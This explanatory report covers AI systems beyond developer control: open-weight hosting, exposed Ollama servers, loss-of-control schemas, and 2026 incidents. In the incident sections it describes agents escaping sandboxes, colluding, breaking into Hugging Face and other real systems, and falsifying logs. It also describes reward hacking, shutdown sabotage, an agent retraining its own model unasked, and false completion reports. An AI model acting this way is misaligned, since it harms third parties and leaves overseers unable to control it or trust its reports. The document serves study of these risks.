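# AI systems operating outside the control of major developers: reported cases and the governance questions they raise

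## What does it mean for an AI system to run outside its developer's control?

An AI system runs outside its developer's control when the organisation that trained the model cannot observe what it does, correct it or stop it. Most people use AI through a website or an app, where the company that built the model runs it on computers it owns or rents, so it can do all three. But some developers publish their models, and copies then run on laptops, office servers and rented machines that the developer has no way of knowing about. In a rarer situation, reported in 2026, agents that AI companies were testing left their closed environments and acted on other organisations' systems. Journalists have called both situations "rogue AI", but they need different remedies, because sealing test environments better does not help control a model that anyone can download.

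### One request, served in two ways

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to shorten a letter to her landlord. The chatbot's app usually sends her text over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model that a provider runs. The provider's servers hold the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. In a process called inference, the servers turn the letter into numbers, pass these through the weights to get a likely next fragment of text, add the fragment and repeat the calculation until the reply is complete. The tenant has no access to the weights at any point. In *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content?*, the law firm Reed Smith gives this lack of access as the defining feature of a closed model.

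The tenant could instead download an open-weight model. Stanford HAI's *What is an Open-Weight Model?* defines this as a model whose core components are public, so that users can run it on their own computers, study it and modify it. A program on her laptop loads the weights into memory and performs the same kind of inference. The letter stays on her laptop, and the program works without a network connection. The newsletter article *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* notes that people who have the weights often lack the training data and training code, so they cannot audit what the model learned from.

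Either arrangement becomes an agent only when someone adds a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a schedule. If the tenant asks for a cheaper flat instead of a shorter letter, the harness feeds listings to the model, and the model outputs an instruction such as "open this page" or "send this message". The harness carries out the instruction and feeds back the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) described in March, is one such harness and can control other applications on the user's machine. The harness and the model can run in different places. For example, a harness on the tenant's laptop can send every request to a closed model on a company's servers.

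An agent's operator is the person who starts it and gives it its task. The host is whoever owns the machines on which the model runs, or a platform from which people download weights. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer is both operator and host, but if they rent a server, the cloud company is the host. The owner of a machine may not know that an agent is on it. Krebs on Security reported that after an attack on a coding assistant called Cline, thousands of systems had the agent OpenClaw installed with full access and without consent.

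### What the developer can do, and what is left of it

A developer that serves its own model can train it to refuse certain requests or use separate software to block inputs and outputs. It can log what users send, search the logs for misuse, and close accounts. It can also limit how customers alter the model. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, OpenAI lets customers fine-tune ChatGPT (train it further on their own examples) through an API, but it prohibits some kinds of training material and requires the data to be stored on its servers. The developer can also change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application built on them had to move to another model or break.

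Not much of this survives once someone else holds the weights:

- **Refusing requests** survives in part. Refusals that come from training travel with the weights, but the new holder can train them away. The filters stay behind on the developer's servers.
- **Logging use** ends. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that people who run inference on their own machines need not share data with the developer. This protects hospitals' and banks' confidential records, and it limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse.
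- **Closing accounts** ends, because there is no account.
- **Changing or withdrawing the model** works only for future downloads, and sometimes not even for those. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over a peer-to-peer network, which no single party controls.

The licence also still applies after a developer releases a model's weights. According to Lawfare, a modified version of Meta's Llama without the original safeguards plausibly violated Meta's terms, but users can in practice alter Llama more freely than ChatGPT because they have the weights. To enforce its licence, a developer must first find out who broke it.

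When an AI system runs outside its developer's control, another company may still control how it is used. Many users of open-weight models rent access from a hosting company, which can log activity, filter content and close accounts much as the developer would have done. Oversight is weakest where one person both operates and hosts the system, because no separate host can take these steps.

### Two questions that news reports merge

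Who holds and runs the model is a separate question from how far the system acts without human direction. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | A person directs each step | The agent selects its own steps towards a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer runs the model** | A company's chatbot shortens the tenant's letter | OpenAI's agents, during a test, break into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face |
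| **Someone else holds the weights and runs the model** | The tenant's laptop shortens the letter | An open-weight model on a rented server looks for flats overnight and writes to landlords |

Every case in the bottom row is outside the developer's control, including the harmless letter. But an agent in the top right cell, however far it strays, still needs inference on the developer's servers for each step, so a developer that notices the problem can end the episode by stopping inference.

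Press accounts often answer only one of the two questions. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) described an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, which led to what Axios called the country's first known autonomous AI hack. The man set the goal and the agent chose the means, so the case belongs in the right-hand column, but its row depends on whose servers ran the model. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) presented this case alongside the AI companies' own incidents and that of a government in the Asia-Pacific that lost 2,500 personnel records to "a swarm of open-source agents". The label "open-source" does not determine the row either, since an open-source harness can call a closed model.

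An August 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot as having escaped their test environments. The AI-generated summary describes how the models acted but not who could recall them. The omission matters for Moonshot, a Chinese developer that announced its Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in July. Once a company has published a model's weights, shutting down its own test doesn't stop the other copies.

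Some writers would drop the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. Furze says none of the cases he lists is a rogue AI, and he sees that as the reason to worry. The objection has force because "rogue" suggests that the system had a motive, while a report should identify the model, operator and host involved.

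### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping, infiltrating

Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) keeps the word "rogue" but distinguishes four types of rogue activity. He argues that people who lump them together will overreact to some and underreact to others. He uses the Hugging Face attack as an example throughout.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery. Criminals and computer viruses did this long before AI agents. Sourbut puts the cost at trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but considers the damage largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching weaknesses. Breaking out means that an agent gets past the boundary of its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which its developer tests it. The Hugging Face case involved both, since the agents left OpenAI's test environment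 and entered another company's systems. But an agent with permission to use the internet can break in somewhere without breaking out.

Sourbut writes that breaking in and breaking out have already happened. Full escape and insider infiltration he calls hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

Security specialists generally take a full escape to mean that the system's weights are on machines the developer doesn't control, so the developer can no longer stop the system by stopping inference on its own machines. How long the system then kept running would depend on its capacity for autonomous replication, which means copying itself to new machines and running there without human help.

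Insider infiltration does not require a break-in. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper that applies personnel security to AI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, using access that an organisation has legitimately given them. The paper argues that the same definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". For example, an agent that handles a company's payroll has access to the payroll system from its first day.

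*“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) offers another classification, sorting the year's headlines by what failed. At OpenAI, agents exploited weaknesses in their containment. At Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular, the fault was a misconfigured evaluation. Miner labels the third case, which involved the coding tool Cursor, a "host-trust handoff". The fourth was a controlled study by Anthropic, not an escape. In the first three, the weak point was in ordinary computing infrastructure. The phrase "breaking out" can be misleading, because an agent that finds an open connection has not had to break anything.

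### The Loss of Control Risk Schema

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. The paper grades the evidence by severity, using a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede a threat and then watch for them. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it appeared, and an indication is documented evidence that it has appeared.

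They name seven indicators: scheming (covert pursuit of misaligned goals behind an appearance of compliance), manipulation of people, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and the gradual drift of a model's behaviour after release. Goal misgeneralisation is the least obvious. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept running right. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and during training both goals had produced the same behaviour.

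The schema has six levels. "Production" means real use, as opposed to research and testing.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on one indicator; the behaviour remains sporadic |
| 3, high | Production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system or context; formerly sporadic behaviour becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
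| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems able to operate outside intended limits while undermining safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective and harm at scale; or a system has pursued misaligned objectives on its own, with cascading effects |

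One experiment in the paper would by itself belong at Level 1. In Palisade Research's first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. In February Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say what level the world had reached. By August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) had assigned Level 2 to three sets of incidents: OpenAI's at Hugging Face, Anthropic's during outside evaluations, and one that the UK AI Security Institute recorded in its own testing. It did so because the behaviour had reached real systems and the cases shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

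The rating looks low against the schema's own criteria. IST found two indicators together in the Hugging Face case, which is a criterion for Level 3. It found three, a criterion for Level 4, in the worst British case, where an agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Other Level 4 criteria were not met, as the incidents were not widespread and the British institute reported no evidence of harm from its case. But the schema joins its criteria with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough. Two careful analysts could rate the same incident differently, so a rating on this scale is better read as IST's judgement than as a measurement.

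### What the two classifications share and what they leave out

Sourbut and IST agree that agents have already reached machines nobody had authorised them to use, and that the most serious outcomes are still in the future. IST's paper mentions models that copied their weights to external servers, but as a research finding, which is consistent with Sourbut's view that full escape remains hypothetical.

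Otherwise, Sourbut's types and IST's levels describe different things. Sourbut's types don't measure scale, so intrusions into one database and into a hundred hospitals both count as breaking in. He also leaves aside why systems misbehave. His types describe events, whereas IST's working group expected people to lose control gradually as they hand over more decisions, with no single break-in to mark when it happened. IST's levels measure scale but not location. An agent still running on its developer's servers and a copy running on a stranger's could both be rated Level 4, though the developer could switch off only the first.

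Neither covers ordinary open-weight use. When the tenant shortens her letter on her laptop, nothing has broken in or out, and no indicator is present. IST's definition depends on the operator's control, and the tenant, as operator, has full control. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), likewise treats loss of control as a malfunction and discusses open-weight models under risk management. Its definition of loss of control, which Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in a framework for responding to such incidents, covers systems that operate outside *anyone's* control. A developer who publishes a model gives control to whoever runs it, so control has not been lost. The same holds if the operator is a fraudster writing scam letters, because the model still does what its operator wants. The harm then falls under malicious use, which IST treats as a separate category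 of risk.

Open-weight use does, however, make readings on IST's scale less reliable. Verma (2026), one of the scale's three authors, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The scale can reflect only incidents that somebody has noticed and documented. OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own records after the summer's incidents, but a developer has no such records when an agent misbehaves on a private computer. Unless a victim or the operator reports the incident, it will not be counted.

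## How does a model come to run where its developer cannot see or stop it?

The simplest way for a model to leave its developer's control is for the developer to publish its weights. People then download the weights and run them as they are, or train them further and share the result. Weights that a developer meant to keep private can also leak. Even if nobody else obtains the weights, an agent can run unseen if its operator stops monitoring it. In an experiment from September 2026, an agent retrained the model it was running on without being asked.

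### Published weights and the models people make from them

A developer that publishes a model uploads the weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, with a licence and a description. After that, the most it can learn from the platform is how often the files are downloaded. Download counts are weak evidence of use, because one person can copy a file to a hundred machines, and an automated system may download the same file every night without ever running it.

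Many users fine-tune the original model into a derivative instead of running it as released, and they no longer need a laboratory to do this. A technique called QLoRA keeps the original weights in compressed form and trains only a small set of additional ones, which greatly reduces the memory required. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* describes how a single developer fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer wanted it to work inside agent harnesses as fluently as a leading model does and stay small enough for consumer hardware.

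The choice of harness can considerably affect a model's performance. The same write-up lists results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. GPT-5 scored 49.6% in one harness and 33.9% in another. Someone who holds a model's weights can therefore improve its performance without altering them, and a developer that tested the model before release will not have tested it in every harness that people later build.

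Derivative models are also less likely to receive a developer's updates. If Alibaba corrects a fault in Qwen, a derivative of the old version keeps the fault, and so does a derivative of that derivative, unless its maker repeats the work.

### Leaked weights

A model's weights are files, and anyone who can read them can copy them. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA model and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted them for public download. Meta asked platforms to remove copies, but people who had already downloaded the files kept them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, confirmed that an employee of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked it. Both developers had already given weights to outsiders, and neither leak is known to have involved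 a break-in.

These cases became public because somebody posted the files. A thief who kept stolen weights for private use would leave much less public evidence, so the known leaks are little evidence of how often theft succeeds. A leak also gives the developer less warning than a planned release, before which it can test for misuse and decide what to leave out. After a leak, the developer may not know which version is in circulation.

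Others can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The Qwen experiment relied on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on examples produced by a stronger one. The company behind the stronger model can close the account that collected the examples, but it can't remove what the smaller model has learned from them.

### Agents whose operators have stopped watching

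The provider of a closed model receives a request for every step an agent takes, but does not see the situation they come from. A request to summarise a web page looks much the same whether the operator is waiting for the answer or forgot about the agent a month ago. As long as the account is in credit and the requests break no rule, the provider has little reason to intervene.

Operators can also be mistaken about what their agents are doing. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers, some of them trying to cause trouble, spent two weeks interacting with agents that had access to tools. They recorded failures that included agents using resources uncontrollably. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. An operator who reads only the agent's reports could think it had stopped when it was still working, or the reverse.

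A provider may also misidentify a model's user from its logs. n8n, a program for automating office work, connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive and stores the credentials it uses to reach them. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports that 76% of the internet-facing n8n servers whose version was readable ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Anyone who took over such a server could send requests to a model provider through the owner's account. The provider could still close the account, which would stop the agent unless its harness could switch to another model. If that model were open-weight and ran on the operator's own machine, the provider could not stop the agent.

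### An agent that retrained its own model

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, identifies Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, as the company behind evaluations in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which Irregular published in September 2026, reports a separate, controlled experiment on what an agent does when it can change the model it runs on.

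The researchers ran two instances of one open-weight model. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented, and at first it got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly, without mentioning training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model.

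The agent identified the shared model as the source of the errors, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service. It could instead have changed the surrounding software, for instance by adding a description of kelp to each request. Because both roles used the same weights, later instances of the agent would also run on this derivative of its original model.

How often agents proposed fine-tuning depended strongly on the circumstances. They proposed it more often when they had access to training tools and weights, and less often when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. In further tests, Irregular found that retraining could put sensitive information into the weights, and the new model could then repeat it without access to the source. Retraining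 also removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that used the shared model.

The experiment shows that an agent can do this, but not how often it would happen in ordinary workplaces. The researchers had given the agent access to the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the new version, and an operator who keeps any one of these out of the agent's reach blocks this path. The invented language also made the model look like the source of the problem, since no model could have learned it beforehand. The new version stayed on the same machines as the old one.

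The experiment shows that the operator of an open-weight model, like its developer, can lose track of it. A company might test a model carefully, approve it, and weeks later be running a different one under the same name. Irregular recommends that organisations decide separately whether an agent may modify a model and whether the resulting model may be deployed.

Fine-tuning requires training data and a training run. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) examines models that edit their own weights, including those of a damaged copy of themselves, and finds that only large models can do this. The models best able to do it are therefore also harder to host.

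### What fits on which machine

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in memory. The amount depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the computer uses to store each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to fewer bits, a form of compression called quantisation, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits each, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 gigabytes (GB). Consumer graphics cards with 16 or 24 GB of memory are common, so the model fits on one, with some room left for the text it is working on.

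| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |

The largest open-weight models need much more memory. At 4 bits, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would require 59 consumer cards with 24 GB each. Eight data-centre chips with 192 GB each would just hold it, as would 18 older chips with 80 GB each. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each fragment of text. This reduces computation but not storage, because the next fragment may need different weights. An owner can keep part of the model in slower memory or on disk, but every reply then takes longer.

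A person with a gaming computer can run a 27-billion-parameter model at home without involving another company. Someone who wants to run the 2.8-trillion-parameter model usually has to rent machines from a cloud company. That company has a customer account and a payment record, and it can switch the machines off even if it never reads what the model writes. Some organisations, including companies, universities and governments, own suitable servers and do not need to rent. A thief who copied the weights of a model this size would also have to find somewhere to run it.

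Small models can also be capable enough to do harm. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* reports Terminal-Bench scores of 59.3% for Qwen3.6 27B and 35.2% for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2025, in the same harness. The Qwen score is for the 16-bit version, which needs 54 GB of memory, and the compressed version may do somewhat worse. Memory still limits who can run the strongest models at any given time without a host, but that limit gives less protection as small models improve.

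### Counting the servers that strangers can reach

Nobody keeps a register of privately run models, so researchers count the ones that are open to the internet by sending requests to very large numbers of addresses and recording which reply like a model server. Most of this work concerns Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains that a new installation accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but requires no login. If the owner opens it to the internet, anyone can use the models on it or load others. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) attributes much of the exposure among self-hosted models to insecure default settings and misconfiguration, though Ollama's default is safe and its exposure comes from the owner's later change.

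SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published the largest count, *Silent Brothers*, in January 2026 with Censys, which scans the whole internet. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported a count for a single day. Cornelißen reports the most recent figure, which comes from the security company Rapid7.

| Count | Period | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 |
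| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100, or about 10,600 without likely decoys |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The first figure is much higher mainly because it counts every host seen at any time in 293 days. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once. Some may be the same machine counted again, since home internet connections often change address. About 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, produced nearly 76% of the observations. This steady group is close in size to the one-day count.

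Scans can also count decoys, which are fake servers that security firms run to attract attackers and that respond much as real ones do. Censys found that over 70% of the Ollama hosts in one Amazon network were each running 49 or more services, which is implausible for a real model server. Excluding hosts with more than 45 services halved the count. SentinelLABS reports no such filter, so its total may be too high. Rapid7's low figure does not establish a decline, because the companies scan and filter differently.

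Censys (2026) announced in October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% in nine months. Hinton gives the underlying counts as 164,088 servers in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. But n8n alone accounts for 113,926 of the later total, and the agent harness OpenClaw comes second. Such software can run on closed models, so the growth figure does not measure how many models have left their developers' control.

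The models running on the Ollama servers were consistent with the memory arithmetic. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the formats it observed, compressed and uncompressed, were 4-bit, and that the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. At 4 bits, models of that size need between 4 and 7 GB of memory. In the one-day count by Censys, about 87% of running models took up less than 10 GB, and only about 1% took up more than 50 GB. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the top three model families under every weighting SentinelLABS used. A handful of developers had therefore made most of the models running on these machines, which were spread across 130 countries, and had no way to reach any of the machines.

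Large cloud companies hosted 32% of the machines, and telephone and home internet networks another 32%. A cloud company can shut down a server on its own premises, but SentinelLABS points out that often no one has the contractual or legal authority to shut down a computer in somebody's home. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method.

Rapid7 examined the lists of models on the 7,675 of these servers it reached and found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of them, or 54.8%. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare numerical address instead of a named source. The owner of such a server may be hosting a model without having chosen it or knowing it is there.

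### What a scan cannot show

A scan finds only machines that accept outside connections, so it would miss the tenant's laptop from the earlier example and a company's model server behind a firewall. The counts therefore show how many machines are exposed, but not how many people run open-weight models. They probably also understate the share of large models, since an organisation that has paid for a multi-chip server has more reason to protect it.

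A server's reply also reveals little about what the server is for. Over 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised "tool-calling", which the researchers read as a sign that the systems were set up to act on other software. But the label shows only that a model can issue instructions to tools, not that anyone has connected it to a harness, so the figure is not a count of servers running agents. The study also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number could be higher, because the researchers saw only instructions that the servers disclosed.

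Asking the model directly is not much better. Censys sent two short questions to its 10,600 servers, and about 1,500 answered at least one. One reply described the model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never published. Models often repeat such descriptions from their training data or instructions, so these replies are poor evidence of which model a server is running.

The Ollama counts do not include agents that run on closed models, because those models' weights stay on the provider's servers. A scan may find the agent's harness if its owner has left it reachable from the internet. The agent's requests to the model appear only in the provider's or operator's logs, if they were recorded at all.

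## When have AI companies lost control of their own agents?

In most of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, days or months passed before anyone read the provider's or operator's logs. Many of these incidents began in tests of hacking ability, for which companies switch off the filters used in their public products to measure what the model itself can do.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

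ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. Each agent gets a target program and a description of one weakness, which it has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, in sandboxes without internet access. The test's creators estimate that for 30% to 40% of the targets the specified weakness offers no way in, so an agent given one of those targets could pass only by cheating.

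Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had got round their isolation by leaving messages in a software store that all the sandboxes shared. One agent started the main message board on the evening of 8 July with a request for help on an impossible task. More than 50 others joined within hours, and by 13 July the agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

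The agents divided up the work. One sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that took on its assignments often passed parts to others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

On 8 and 9 July agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the shared store. They looked for a way into Hugging Face, which they expected to hold material about ExploitGym, and on 11 July they began running their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to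 help the other agents. At least one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained the attack as an attempt to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate valid flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit them because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would check how an agent obtained its flag. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

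The figure of 1,200 is better supported than the findings about motive, because it comes from a simple text search for agents that had used the board. To study motives, the investigators had to interpret about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, apparently as small trials. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

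### What OpenAI missed

The behaviour had started two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had used the shared store to get online, and around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and decided the run could continue.

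On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared store and it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, tightened the restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response had not understood what the first message board meant, and the new one appeared on 8 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was responsible when it announced the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged agents on the company's internal network. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands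 on Hugging Face's servers, investigators linked them to the attack when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

In its first statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The dates in the technical report fit the newspaper's account better. OpenAI's team did find the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were the attackers.

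The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also used accounts on four other services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

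Training may have encouraged the behaviour. Axios describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the tools they were meant to use did not work, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. An agent rewarded in this way learns to look for another method when the intended one fails, including methods its developer meant to block.

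### Public websites as message boards

In late July OpenAI said that it had found no other activity as severe or as large. On 4 September a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had also been using DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names they had chosen. Fortune (2026) puts the period at roughly two months. The number of names is a poor guide to the number of agents, since an agent can pick a new name whenever it posts.

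Accounts of the task differ. Ars Technica took it to be a test of hacking ability. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, a software developer's running log of such cases (Willison, 2026), describes a web research benchmark that gave the agents controlled internet access. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the agents were trading answers on a timed test. Later findings by the collective and other volunteers better fit a research task. For example, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

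Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that at least twelve other websites were involved. Between May and July, agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They also used other people's access keys to query a public FBI site for crime statistics. The researchers stressed that the agents had not entered a private FBI database. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because their developer had already allowed them to read the web. The agents used that access to post on it and share answers.

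The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records. Willison quotes its findings, which include edits by OpenAI agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits to Wikipedia's practice pages seem to have begun on 12 May, a day after the first edits on the German wiki. Three members of the Nightingale collective also reported a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI had not disclosed that attack.

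More serious cases emerged in the autumn. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), Australia opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files on a government server and wrote files to it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. A notification does not necessarily mean a break-in, and the total may include sites where agents only left a message. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them.

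OpenAI has since changed how it monitors training. In early October, its chief strategy officer said that staff could now immediately stop a training run if a model went online in ways it should not, according to a report from the Australian parliament that Willison quotes.

### Tests with an internet connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In all six, the task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find data hidden on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular,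 had left the connection open.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. When it could not reach the fictional company, it found the real one online and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. The package was installed on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unconnected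 with the exercise.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its hacking tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing, and on 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

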